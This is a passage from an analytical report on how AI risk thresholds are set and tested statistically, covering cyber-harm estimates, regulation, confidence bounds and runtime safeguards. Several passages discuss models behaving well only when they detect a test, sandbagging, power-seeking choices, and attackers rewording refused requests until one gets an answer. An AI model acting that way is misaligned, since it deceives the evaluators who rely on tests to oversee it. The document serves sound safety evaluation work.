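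But they didn't want a risk threshold to determine even where the capability threshold is set. A developer whose own risk estimates indicated that a capability threshold was too lax might still keep it, because the capability was very beneficial or the estimates seemed unreliable. They also worried that a strict rule would tempt developers to produce low estimates. One remedy is to ask different experts about different stages of an attack, so that no single expert controls the final figure. If an estimate exceeded the risk threshold, the developer might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto.

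This is a reasonable response to poor estimates, but it gives the developer a lot of freedom. If a developer may set aside unreliable estimates, and all estimates are unreliable, the risk threshold never has to change the developer's decisions. How well the proposal works therefore depends on the board or regulator that reviews the exceptions.

### From scenarios to expected harm: the cyber estimate

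Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to carry out such a derivation. Their aim was a common minimum that outsiders could check, so that no company would feel pressure to match a competitor's weaker threshold. For cyberattacks, they started with ten scenarios, from simple phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure, and calculated the yearly harm from each as:

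expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Anterola and colleagues started with an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this total among the ten scenarios and then estimated how many attacks AI would add. For phishing, they assumed that there would be 80 million attempts a year without AI, and that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add 20%, or 16 million. If 12% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $10,000, the additional harm is $19.2 billion a year.

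The next step was to adjust the total for how the developer releases the model. Released openly, it causes twice the harm of ordinary public access, because anyone can copy it and remove its safeguards. Screening customers and monitoring their use reduces the harm. The results for the low, central and high estimates of cybercrime were:

| Release | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
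| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Screened customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compared these figures with $1 billion, the level of damage in California's AI safety law. The figure for public access is above $1 billion in every column. In the central case, safeguards would have to remove 98.5% of the exposure from public access to bring it below that level.

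The last step was to find a measurable indicator of the risk. They looked for a test that current models had not mastered, that independent groups had validated and that measured something close to the harm. They chose a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, while earlier models never did. Under the proposed minimum, a developer must add safeguards once its model can complete the attack at all within a fixed limit on computation.

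However, the calculation doesn't support this threshold. The test result affects only two of the ten scenarios, and most of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other simple attacks. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still cause $49.9 billion of harm, about 50 times the reference level. If $1 billion a year were the real limit, developers would have had to restrict models well before any passed the test. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They justify it instead by the jump from no completed attacks to some.

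The proposed rule also has a statistical flaw: one lucky run can decide whether a developer must add safeguards, which the rule is supposed to prevent. It requires safeguards when the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero. With the interval it uses (Clopper–Pearson), this happens whenever there is at least one success.

The other inputs are also weak, as the researchers acknowledge. They guessed the division among scenarios and the effects of the release conditions. If they underestimated exposure by a factor of about 3.2, the figure for screened customers would exceed $1 billion in the central case. They also leave out AI's benefits for defenders. Even if defenders stopped all the additional simple attacks, the harm from public access would still be about $18 billion, but this estimate relies on the 60% success rate from the simulated network. A second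 method in the paper, which multiplies the chances of success at each stage, gives a rate of 8.4%.

Finally, the comparison with $1 billion mixes two quantities. The law refers to damage from a single incident, while the estimate adds up millions of frauds over a year. A limit on expected yearly harm can't distinguish a steady stream of small losses from a rare disaster.

### Why the biological evidence was too thin

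Anterola and colleagues used the same formula for biological weapons but decided that they could not yet set a threshold. With cybercrime, researchers can correct a bad estimate using records of attempts and losses. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to give a useful frequency, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three numbers, but no data exist to test their estimates.

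The available tests cover only parts of the process. An attack can be divided into six stages, each of which must succeed. Current models already do very well on tests of the early, informational stages. The later stages depend more on physical materials and practical skill, so a large improvement in planning may not change the overall probability of success much if the later stages remain difficult. If one stage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance for the whole attack can't be higher, however good the plan is. But laboratory automation and AI design tools may make the later stages easier too.

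Trials that measure the whole process would be more informative, but only Anthropic has run them. People with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it, and the ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. A model might also perform worse when it recognises that it is being tested.

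Anterola and colleagues instead describe the threshold they would like to use. A model would cross it if experts' estimates, combined in a simulation, showed that the model multiplies the chance of a successful attack by more than a set ratio, such as 2, mostly by helping with the difficult stages. Nobody has yet collected those estimates in a form that several companies accept. A ratio alone would also not limit absolute risk.

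For AI systems that speed up AI research, one proposal abandons estimates of harm in favor of a limit that the companies had already accepted. Anthropic's policy refers to progress at twice the normal rate, which the proposal assumes lasts a year, and OpenAI's refers to five times the normal rate for several months. If "several" means three, both limits amount to 12 additional months of progress. The proposal uses OpenAI's version as a common minimum, and by its calculation Mythos Preview had reached 2.66 times the earlier rate. Using a limit that companies already accept makes agreement easier, but the limit may still be too lax.

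Later work has not overturned the advice of Koessler and colleagues. Anterola and colleagues follow it explicitly, and their estimates show why it is still needed. The advice applies mainly to rare catastrophes from general-purpose models. A company that can measure how often its refund agent leaks data has no similar reason to avoid basing its deployment decision on a risk threshold.

### What current rules limit

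A rule can limit the probability of harm, as the aviation standard does, or a test score, or neither. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Commitment 4 of its safety chapter, a developer must define in advance what risk it will accept, and then use that definition to decide whether to proceed. The Code requires measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, to which the developer may add risk estimates, but the developer chooses the levels. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code also requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term.

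California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define catastrophic risk in terms of a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. California's law is in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither definition specifies a maximum acceptable probability for such an event.

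xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) does contain numbers. The company's criteria for deployment are that its model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons, and is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

| Rule | Number it contains | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| American aviation guidance | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | A probability of harm |
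| EU Code, Commitment 4 | None | Whatever the developer chooses |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Neither; they define the harm that counts |
| xAI, restricted queries | Fewer than 1 in 20 answered | A test score |
| xAI, dishonesty | Less than 1 in 2 on MASK | A test score |
| OpenAI, cyber thresholds | None | Neither; they describe an ability |

A test score can differ greatly from the probability of harm. Suppose a model answers 1 in 20 restricted queries. Someone who keeps rewording a refused request has a 64% chance of getting an answer within 20 attempts and a 99% chance within 100, if the attempts are independent. Whether harm follows depends on how many people try and what they do with the answer, and the test doesn't measure either. The limit on dishonesty is even harder to interpret, because a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass.

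Thresholds that describe abilities in words leave more to judgement. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which describes harm without giving a number. OpenAI's refers to abilities such as automating attacks on well-defended targets. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026, so when Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5 on the simulated network, only OpenAI had a formal threshold that its model could cross. OpenAI later announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, its higher cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues had found no equivalent level at the other two companies.

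Even a company may have trouble applying its own wording. One of Anthropic's biological thresholds applies to models that would "significantly help" expert-backed groups cause damage far beyond past catastrophes. Anthropic admitted in April 2026 that, read literally, many models already provide significant help, and said it would probably revise the text. It wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced groups but had not crossed the threshold. Both statements may be correct, since the threshold also depends on the scale of the damage, but outsiders have no number to check them against.

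A regulator could fairly easily turn the American definitions into real thresholds by adding a probability and a unit of exposure, for example a 1 in 100,000 chance per developer per year of an incident that kills more than 50 people. It would be harder to choose that probability and to show that a developer meets it.

### Who should decide

Duffey calls thresholds institutional decisions, but this doesn't settle which institution should make them. Koessler and colleagues believe regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, particularly when a company's activities harm others. In support, they cite Abrahamsen and Aven's *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities and not the industry?* (2012).

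Suppose a leak costs 100 units. The company bears 20 of these through fines and lost business, and its customers bear the other 80. Raising ε from 1% to 3% would let the company use a policy that earns 1 unit more. The company's expected loss would rise by 0.02 × 20, or 0.4, which is less than it gains, so it prefers the laxer limit. But the total expected loss would rise by 0.02 × 100, or 2, which is more than the gain, so the company and its customers together would be worse off. Even a careful and honest company would prefer the laxer limit if it counted only its own costs.

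One reply is that regulators know too little to set the limits. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, and a regulator without this knowledge might ban something harmless or allow something dangerous. Koessler and colleagues accept part of this but point out that companies lack the intelligence governments have about how many malicious actors exist, what they want and where society is vulnerable.

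The reply is also stronger against some tasks than others. A regulator can decide how many data leaks the public should tolerate without knowing how often an agent leaks data. It needs the company's information to account for the cost of safeguards, and much more information to check whether the company meets the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to disclose their estimates and reasoning, and might have to make their own estimates. Without such checks, a company under a strict limit has an incentive to understate its risk.

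Companies currently set most thresholds themselves, and few have strong internal checks. A company is a poor substitute for a regulator if nobody independent can object to its thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' published policies against practices from other high-risk industries and gave them overall scores between 8% and 34%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The study assessed only written policies, so the companies' actual practice may be better.

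Current law may discourage precise limits. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates the framework it published, but not for publishing a lax one. A promise to keep the leak rate below 1 in 100,000 can be checked by measurement, so it is much easier to show that a company broke it than that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a common minimum would need an oversight body with the power to audit and penalise companies, and that no existing body has this role.

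It would be sensible for a public authority to set the maximum risk to outsiders, and the unit for measuring it, after consulting the people exposed. Companies could adopt stricter limits and choose their own safeguards. They would still have to set limits on losses that only they bear, where their incentives are sound and a regulator has little reason to intervene. For general-purpose models, the authority would have to begin with capability thresholds and add risk limits as risk estimates improve. For a narrow system such as the refund agent, it could set a limit on leaks now, if someone other than the company can check the number of leaks.

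## Testing whether a policy meets the thresholds

Nobody can observe a policy's violation probability directly, so Duffey's rule compares the share of violations in the test runs with ε, the limit set by a company or an authority. Duffey also reports a confidence interval, but it doesn't affect whether the policy passes.

A policy can pass the test by luck. Suppose the maximum allowed violation rate, ε, is 5% and a policy breaks the constraint in 6% of cases. In 500 test runs it causes 30 violations on average, but about one time in five it causes 25 or fewer and passes.

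The evaluator can prevent most of these mistakes by comparing ε with an upper confidence bound instead. The 95% upper bound is the violation probability at which a policy would have a 5% chance of doing at least as well as this one. A policy with 16 violations in 500 runs has an observed rate of 3.2% and a bound of 4.8%, so it passes. One more violation would raise the bound to just over 5%, and the policy would fail. The policy with a true rate of 6% now passes about 0.3% of the time, and no policy above the limit has more than a 5% chance of passing.

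Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound, and several recent proposals for testing AI systems rely on it. *AgentAssay* (2026), for instance, uses it to prove that an agent below the required pass rate will rarely receive a pass. Approximate intervals are less safe when violations are rare, as *CORE-RL* (2026) warns. Duffey's default is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test results themselves. If the test produced no violations, none of those samples contains one either, and the interval runs from zero to zero. (Duffey allows the exact bound when there are few runs.)

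### How many clean runs a limit requires

Suppose a policy causes no violations in n independent runs. A policy whose violation probability is exactly ε would achieve this with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The upper bound falls to ε when that probability falls to 5%, so:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε)

For small ε, the required number of clean runs is close to 3 / ε. The exact value for a limit of 1 in 1,000 is 2,994.2, so the evaluator needs 2,995 clean runs.

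| Limit | Runs needed with no violations | Runs needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in a million | About 3.0 million | About 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion | About 3.0 billion | About 4.7 billion |

If each run takes a minute, three billion runs take about 5,700 years of computing time. The limit derived earlier for a large service, one violation in 365 billion tasks, would require about 1.1 trillion runs without a violation.

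A single violation in a test of 2,995 runs fails the policy. The observed rate is only a third of the limit, but the upper bound is 1.6 in 1,000, which is above the limit. The evaluator can't then extend the test to 4,742 runs and use the last column of the table, because this would give the policy two chances to pass, and a policy exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. An evaluator who wants a second stage has to plan it in advance and make both stages stricter.

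The test also rejects many policies that meet the limit. A policy whose violation probability is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a violation. To have a 95% chance of passing, a policy needs a violation probability of about 1/58 of the limit. Longer tests that allow a few violations reject fewer policies that are safe but not perfect.

All these figures assume independent runs drawn from the same distribution, a condition that CORE-RL and *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) both state. Repeating a small set of test cases doesn't satisfy it. Suppose a policy always breaks the constraint in 1% of situations and never in the rest. An evaluator who picks 30 situations and runs each 100 times has a 74% chance of seeing no violations in 3,000 runs, even though the policy's violation probability is ten times the limit of 1 in 1,000.

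### Testing a long task in stages

Some violations require an agent to complete several stages in a row, so an evaluator can test each stage separately. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a published test of this kind. Two of Google's Gemini models had each made ten attempts from the start of each stage of a four-stage task, and every attempt had failed. Each model's forty failures imply, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the whole task in one attempt is at most about 6 in 100,000. Testing the whole task directly would take about 61,000 failed attempts to establish the same bound.

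The risk over many attempts depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the same forty results show that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for 169 attempts at a stage, and a computer-assisted proof raises this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results show this for only 10 attempts. The gap grows with the number of attempts. To show that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-stage task in a million attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,200 clean results if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if they erase none.

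These savings depend on the strong assumption that the agent's chance of success at a stage never exceeds the tested chance, whatever has happened before. Suppose a faulty permission setting exists in 10% of deployments and lets the agent through both stages of a two-stage task. Each stage then has a success rate of 10%, and multiplying the rates gives 1%, but the agent completes the task in 10% of deployments. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that their test doesn't check this assumption, and they cite earlier research showing that stage-based estimates can understate success on the whole task.

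### Choosing among several candidates

The more policies an organisation tests, the more likely it is that an unsafe one will pass by luck. Suppose it tests 20 policies that each have a true rate of 6%, and passes any whose observed rate is within a limit of 5%. At least one will pass 99% of the time. Using an upper bound instead reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A policy barely above 5% has a 3.4% chance of passing the 500-run test, so if all 20 are like this, at least one will pass about half the time. If risky policies earn more, an organisation that looks for the highest expected utility may well choose the one that passed by luck.

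The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of candidates. Each of the 20 policies may then have only a 0.25% chance of wrongly passing, so the chance that at least one does is at most 20 × 0.25%, or 5%. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, each candidate then needs 5,989 clean runs instead of 2,995. This number grows slowly as candidates are added, reaching 9,899 for a thousand candidates.

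The organisation doesn't need to correct for testing two thresholds. A policy must pass both tests to be admissible, so one that exceeds either limit has at most a 5% chance of approval, even if it is certain to pass the other test.

Separating the choice of policy from the test often takes fewer runs. The organisation could give each of the 20 candidates 500 runs, pick a favourite and then test only that one on 2,995 fresh runs. This takes 12,995 runs in total, compared with 119,780 for the Bonferroni method. But if the favourite fails, the organisation can't test the next one at the same error level without weakening the guarantee.

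Reusing test cases is riskier, because a developer who keeps changing a policy until it passes a fixed test is choosing among candidates without accounting for how many were tried. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that repeatedly use the same benchmark to decide which self-modifications to keep. It sets a lower confidence bound on the improvement from each change, using the tasks where the old and new versions get different results.

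### Algorithms with statistical guarantees

Seldonian algorithms build the separate test into the training method. The developer splits the data in two, using one part to train a candidate model and the other to calculate an upper bound on its unsafe behaviour. If the bound is above the permitted limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The probability that it returns a model that exceeds the limit is at most a level the developer chooses, such as 5%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies this method to language models trained on people's judgements of their responses.

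The guarantee holds only if the safety data is used once. If the developer changes the settings after a failure and retests on the same data up to ten times, the chance of wrongly approving a model could be as high as 50%. To keep trying, the developer needs new data or a correction for repeated testing.

*Learn then Test* (2021) presents a method for choosing among many settings of one system. Suppose a company wants to know how large a refund the refund agent can issue without an employee's approval. The company counts a wrong refund as a violation, sets ε at 5% and tests each candidate sum in 500 independent runs. The p-value for each sum is the probability that a policy with a violation rate of exactly 5% would cause no more violations than were observed in those runs.

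| Approval needed above | Violations | Observed rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 8 | 1.6% | Below 0.001 |
| $100 | 12 | 2.4% | 0.003 |
| $200 | 16 | 3.2% | 0.034 |
| $500 | 22 | 4.4% | 0.31 |

All four settings pass if the company looks only at the observed rate. Learn then Test accepts a setting only if its p-value is low enough to keep the chance of even one false pass to at most 5%. With the Bonferroni correction, each p-value must be at most 0.0125, so only the first two settings pass. The company can also accept the $200 setting if it decides beforehand to test the settings from strictest to loosest, each at the full 5%, and to stop at the first failure. This is valid because a false pass can happen only if the first setting that is truly over the limit passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

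This method suits the admissibility rule because it produces a set of acceptable settings, and the guarantee covers all of them at once, so the company can pick the one with the highest expected utility without further correction.

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee but needs less data. For violations, it chooses the loosest setting for which (k + 1) / (n + 1) is at most ε, where k is the number of violations in n runs. The $500 setting passes, since 23 / 501 is 4.6%. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, 999 clean runs are enough. The method requires that any violation that occurs under a stricter setting also occurs under a looser one. Its guarantee is an average over all the test samples the company might have drawn, so the violation rate of the chosen setting may still exceed the limit. That could suit a company that calibrates hundreds of small systems and cares about the total number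 of violations, but a regulator approving one policy should want the stronger guarantee.

Other researchers use upper bounds to decide when a language model should answer. *COIN* (2025) lets a model answer only when its uncertainty is below a cut-off, and uses an upper bound to keep those answers' error rate within a limit. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies the same kind of bound to models that judge other models' work. COIN also offers a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but much looser for rare errors. After 2,995 clean runs, the exact upper bound is 0.1%, while Hoeffding's is 2.2%.

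### A proposed certificate for neural networks

Regulators could use statistical tests of this kind to approve AI systems. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a two-stage procedure modelled on aviation. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and defines the range of inputs, ε, that the certificate will cover, such as camera images with a certain amount of glare. (Their ε is not the violation threshold.) The developer then tests whether the system meets the failure limit. The tests need only the system's inputs and outputs, so an outside body can repeat them.

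The second stage uses two existing tools. One of them, RoMA, starts with an input that the network classifies correctly and makes many small random changes to it. For each changed version, it records the network's highest confidence score for any wrong answer. It then uses the Anderson–Darling test to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and if they don't, it tries to transform them so that they do. From the fitted distribution, it calculates the probability that a random change would push a wrong answer's score above a set level. If the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the level is 0.50, a wrong answer would have to score six standard deviations above the average, which has a probability of about one in a billion.

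gRoMA extends this from one input to a whole category, such as images of pedestrians. It draws a random sample of images, applies RoMA to each one the network classifies correctly and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, and the system passes if the resulting upper bound is below the limit.

The evidence for RoMA comes from small cases where researchers could calculate the correct answer. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, its estimates differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test of language models with random typing errors, RoMA estimated that the output would be robust in 94.44% and 93.94% of cases, and the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. The scores in such tests often fail the normality check, so the formal guarantee doesn't apply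 even though the estimates were close.

These results don't show that the method works for very rare failures. An error of 0.17 percentage points is harmless when the failure rate is around 5%, but it is 1.7 million times a limit of one in a billion. To test against such a limit, RoMA has to extend the fitted curve far beyond the data. With 1,000 changed images, none of the scores is likely to be near six standard deviations from the average, so the normality check can't confirm the curve's shape there. If the true standard deviation were 0.055 instead of 0.05, the failure probability would be about 25 times as high. And if 1 in 10,000 changes triggered a separate fault, a sample of 1,000 would miss it 90% of the time.

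Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic emergency brake and a limit of one in a billion per hour. They divide the limit among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, weighting the failure probability under each condition by how often it occurs. For example, if glare is present 10% of the time, scratches 1% and noise always, the system could have failure probabilities of 3, 20 and 0.5 in a billion under these conditions, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1. They present this as a proof of concept and report no measurements from a real brake.

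A real certification would face at least three difficulties. Levy and Perl say a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size for a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, but they don't give the result, which is about 2.3 billion billion images. Direct testing with no failures would need 4.6 billion. The procedure also starts from images the network already classifies correctly, so a brake that misses 2% of pedestrians in ordinary light could still pass. Finally, the limit applies to an hour of driving, while RoMA measures failures per changed image, and a camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour.

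The first stage doesn't depend on these tools. An authority could publish a limit and a range of inputs, and let developers use exact bounds for limits that are practical to test. Levy and Perl also admit that a test based on Hoeffding's inequality may reject safe systems, and that their certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the chosen range.

### Estimating rare violations

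An evaluator who knows where violations are likely can use importance sampling, which concentrates the tests there and corrects for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose 1 in 100,000 messages to the refund agent contains an attack, and the agent leaks data in 2% of attacks. The true violation probability is 2 in 10 million, so an evaluator who samples ordinary traffic would need 500 million tasks to see about 100 leaks.

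The evaluator instead builds a test of 10,000 tasks, half of them with attacks. Attacks are 50,000 times as common in this test as in real traffic, so each leak during an attack counts as 0.00002 of a leak (0.00001 / 0.5). If the agent leaks data in 100 of the 5,000 attacks, the estimate is 100 × 0.00002 / 10,000, or 2 leaks per 10 million tasks, with a standard error of about 10% of the estimate.

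The estimate depends on the assumed frequency of attacks, so if attacks really occur in 1 message in 1,000, the true leak rate is 100 times the estimate. It is also sensitive to leaks in the other 5,000 tasks, because a leak in an ordinary task has a weight of almost 2, compared with 0.00002 for a leak in an attack. If none of those ordinary tasks produces a leak, the evaluator can conclude only that their leak rate is below about 6 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times the estimate. Importance sampling therefore can't rule out dangers the evaluator hasn't anticipated, although it measures known ones well.

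Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a particular prompt. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Their algorithm steers its search towards harmful responses and adds up the probabilities the model originally assigned to those it finds. If these total 0.0004, the model's true rate of harmful responses to that prompt is at least 0.0004. This is certain, rather than a bound with 95% confidence, provided the classifier labels the responses correctly. Such a bound can prove that a policy is inadmissible, but it cannot prove that a policy is admissible, because the search may have missed other harmful responses.

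Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict violations that haven't happened yet. For each test query, they measure how likely the model is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if this is one in a million. They then look at how the most dangerous queries get worse as the number of queries grows. Their method assumes that −ln(p), where p is the probability for the most dangerous query, shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase. Suppose the worst 1 in 100 queries has a probability of 1 in a million and the worst 1 in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. Then −ln(p) has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5, and the forecast continues in the same way:

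| Query | −ln(p) | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 0.017 |

The method fits a line to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. In a trial on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, it used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries, was too low 72% of the time. The first method also predicted how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking and similar actions in multiple-choice questions, though such answers may be a poor guide to what a model does in open-ended work.

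These forecasts are useful for finding risks that a small test would miss, but they shouldn't replace an upper bound. A few very inaccurate forecasts raised the average error to a factor of about 50. The forecasts also lack confidence intervals, which Jones and colleagues list as future work. A developer could reasonably delay deployment because of a high forecast, but a forecast just below ε is weak evidence that a policy meets the limit.

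### Confidence bounds for tail loss

κ needs an upper bound for the same reason as ε, but tail loss is harder to bound because a rare loss can be very large. One simple method assumes that the test missed some of the worst cases. With n independent runs and 95% confidence, the share it may have missed, d, is at most √(1.5 / n). The evaluator gives this share the largest possible loss and fills the rest of the tail with the worst observed losses.

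Suppose the largest possible loss is 100 and the refund agent's test results match its true probabilities exactly, so the observed tail loss is 33. With 10,000 runs, d is 1.22%. The worst 5% then consists of 1.22 percentage points at a loss of 100, the observed 1 point of leaks, also at 100, and 2.78 points of months with many wrong refunds, at 20. The average loss over this 5% is 56.

| Runs | Upper bound on tail loss |
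|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98 |
| 10,000 | 56 |
| 100,000 | 40.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 35 |

With κ at 40, the agent fails the test even after 100,000 runs, although its true tail loss is well below the limit. More refined methods give tighter bounds, but every method requires either a maximum loss or an assumption about the shape of the tail. If a leak could cause a loss of 1,000, the bound after 10,000 runs rises from 56 to 276, even though no such leak occurred. Restricting what the agent can reach also helps, because it lowers the largest possible loss.

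### When the scenario generator is wrong

These bounds account for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of runs grows, but not for a scenario generator that produces the wrong situations. Suppose the refund agent leaks data in 1 in 10,000 ordinary tasks but in 10% of tasks with an attached file. Attached files appear in 0.1% of test tasks, but in 5% of real ones after the company adds an upload button. The test measures a violation probability of about 0.02%, while the true figure is about 0.5%. A longer test would make the company more confident in the 0.02% figure without correcting it.

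If the company can estimate the share s of real situations that the generator never produces, it can include s in the bound. In the worst case, the policy always breaks the constraint in those situations, so the violation probability could be as high as (1 − s)u + s, where u is the upper bound from the test. With 2,995 clean runs and 1% of situations missing, the bound is 1.1% instead of 0.1%. The company can establish a limit of 1 in 1,000 without assumptions about the missing situations only if the generator covers more than 99.9% of real situations.

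Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release, which would reduce s, though they acknowledge that usage changes over time. Jackson and colleagues describe a method for finding dangers that have not yet appeared in any records. It systematically examines what a system can do, what it knows, what it can access and where it could cause harm, and traces each harm back to possible causes. A company could use the resulting list to find gaps in its generator, though the method gives broad risk levels instead of precise probabilities.

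Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing harmful requests and complying with them in 5 to 20% of cases after minor changes in wording or format. A test that uses only one style of request may therefore measure a rate that applies only to that style.

An attacker looks for situations in which the policy fails, so the average failure rate in typical situations is a poor measure of the risk. If 1 message in 100,000 makes the agent leak data, ordinary customers will rarely send one, but an attacker who finds one can cause a leak every time. The evaluator therefore has to include attackers in the generator and let them make a realistic number of attempts and learn from failures. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who didn't adapt to the model's responses, so even an accurate forecast could understate the danger from real attackers.

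A model that can detect tests may behave well only during them. If it detects 90% of test runs and never breaks the constraint in those, only about 300 of the 2,995 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves in use, and they support a limit of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If it detects every test, no number of runs is enough. Evaluators can make tests harder to detect, for example by replaying real tasks with harmless copies of the real tools. But they can seldom prove that the model didn't detect a test, so checking its behaviour after release is essential.

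### Bounds over several models of the world

An organisation that isn't sure which scenario generator is right can require a policy to pass under each plausible one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for checking individual actions while a system runs. The paper compares it to a committee whose members have different theories of the world, all consistent with the evidence. If the committee averages its members' predictions, the others may outvote a member whose warning is correct. Acting on the most pessimistic prediction avoids this, because the true risk can't be higher than that prediction as long as one member is right.

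Theories are rarely equally plausible, so the proposal drops the least likely ones. The system ranks its theories by their probability given the data. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total probability of that theory and all the more likely ones. It then rejects an action if any remaining theory gives a probability of harm above the limit. Suppose the refund agent wants to issue a large refund, the limit is 5%, and the system has three theories about the company's payment software:

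| Theory | Probability given the data | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The software checks every refund | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| It checks most refunds | 0.25 | 2% |
| It checks none | 0.05 | 30% |

The average probability of harm is about 2.1%, so a system that uses the average allows the refund. With α at 0.1, the system excludes the third theory because 0.05 is less than 0.1 × 1. The highest remaining risk is 2%, so it allows the refund. With α at 0.01, the system keeps the third theory and refuses the refund.

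Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory stays on the list at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is less than δ times the initial probability the system gave that theory. If the three theories began as equally likely and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0167, so the guarantee applies to an α of 0.01 but not 0.1. The proof requires the true theory to be among those the system considers, which is a demanding condition for a system that acts in the real world.

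The proposal was tested in a simple game. An agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times and learns about their average rewards as it plays. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the game ends in an explosion, so the actions with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. With α close to 0, the safeguard prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent got little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse on both reward and explosions.

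Even a safeguard that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when the limit was a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions at that limit have a 93% chance of causing an explosion.

A system that keeps more theories refuses more harmless actions, because it refuses an action if even one theory predicts harm. Suppose it keeps 20 theories and each one wrongly predicts harm for 3% of harmless actions. If their mistakes are independent, the system refuses 46% of harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. One remedy they suggest is to have a mentor show the system which actions are harmless. They also don't yet know how to calculate the probabilities of realistic theories quickly enough, or how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in the estimates.

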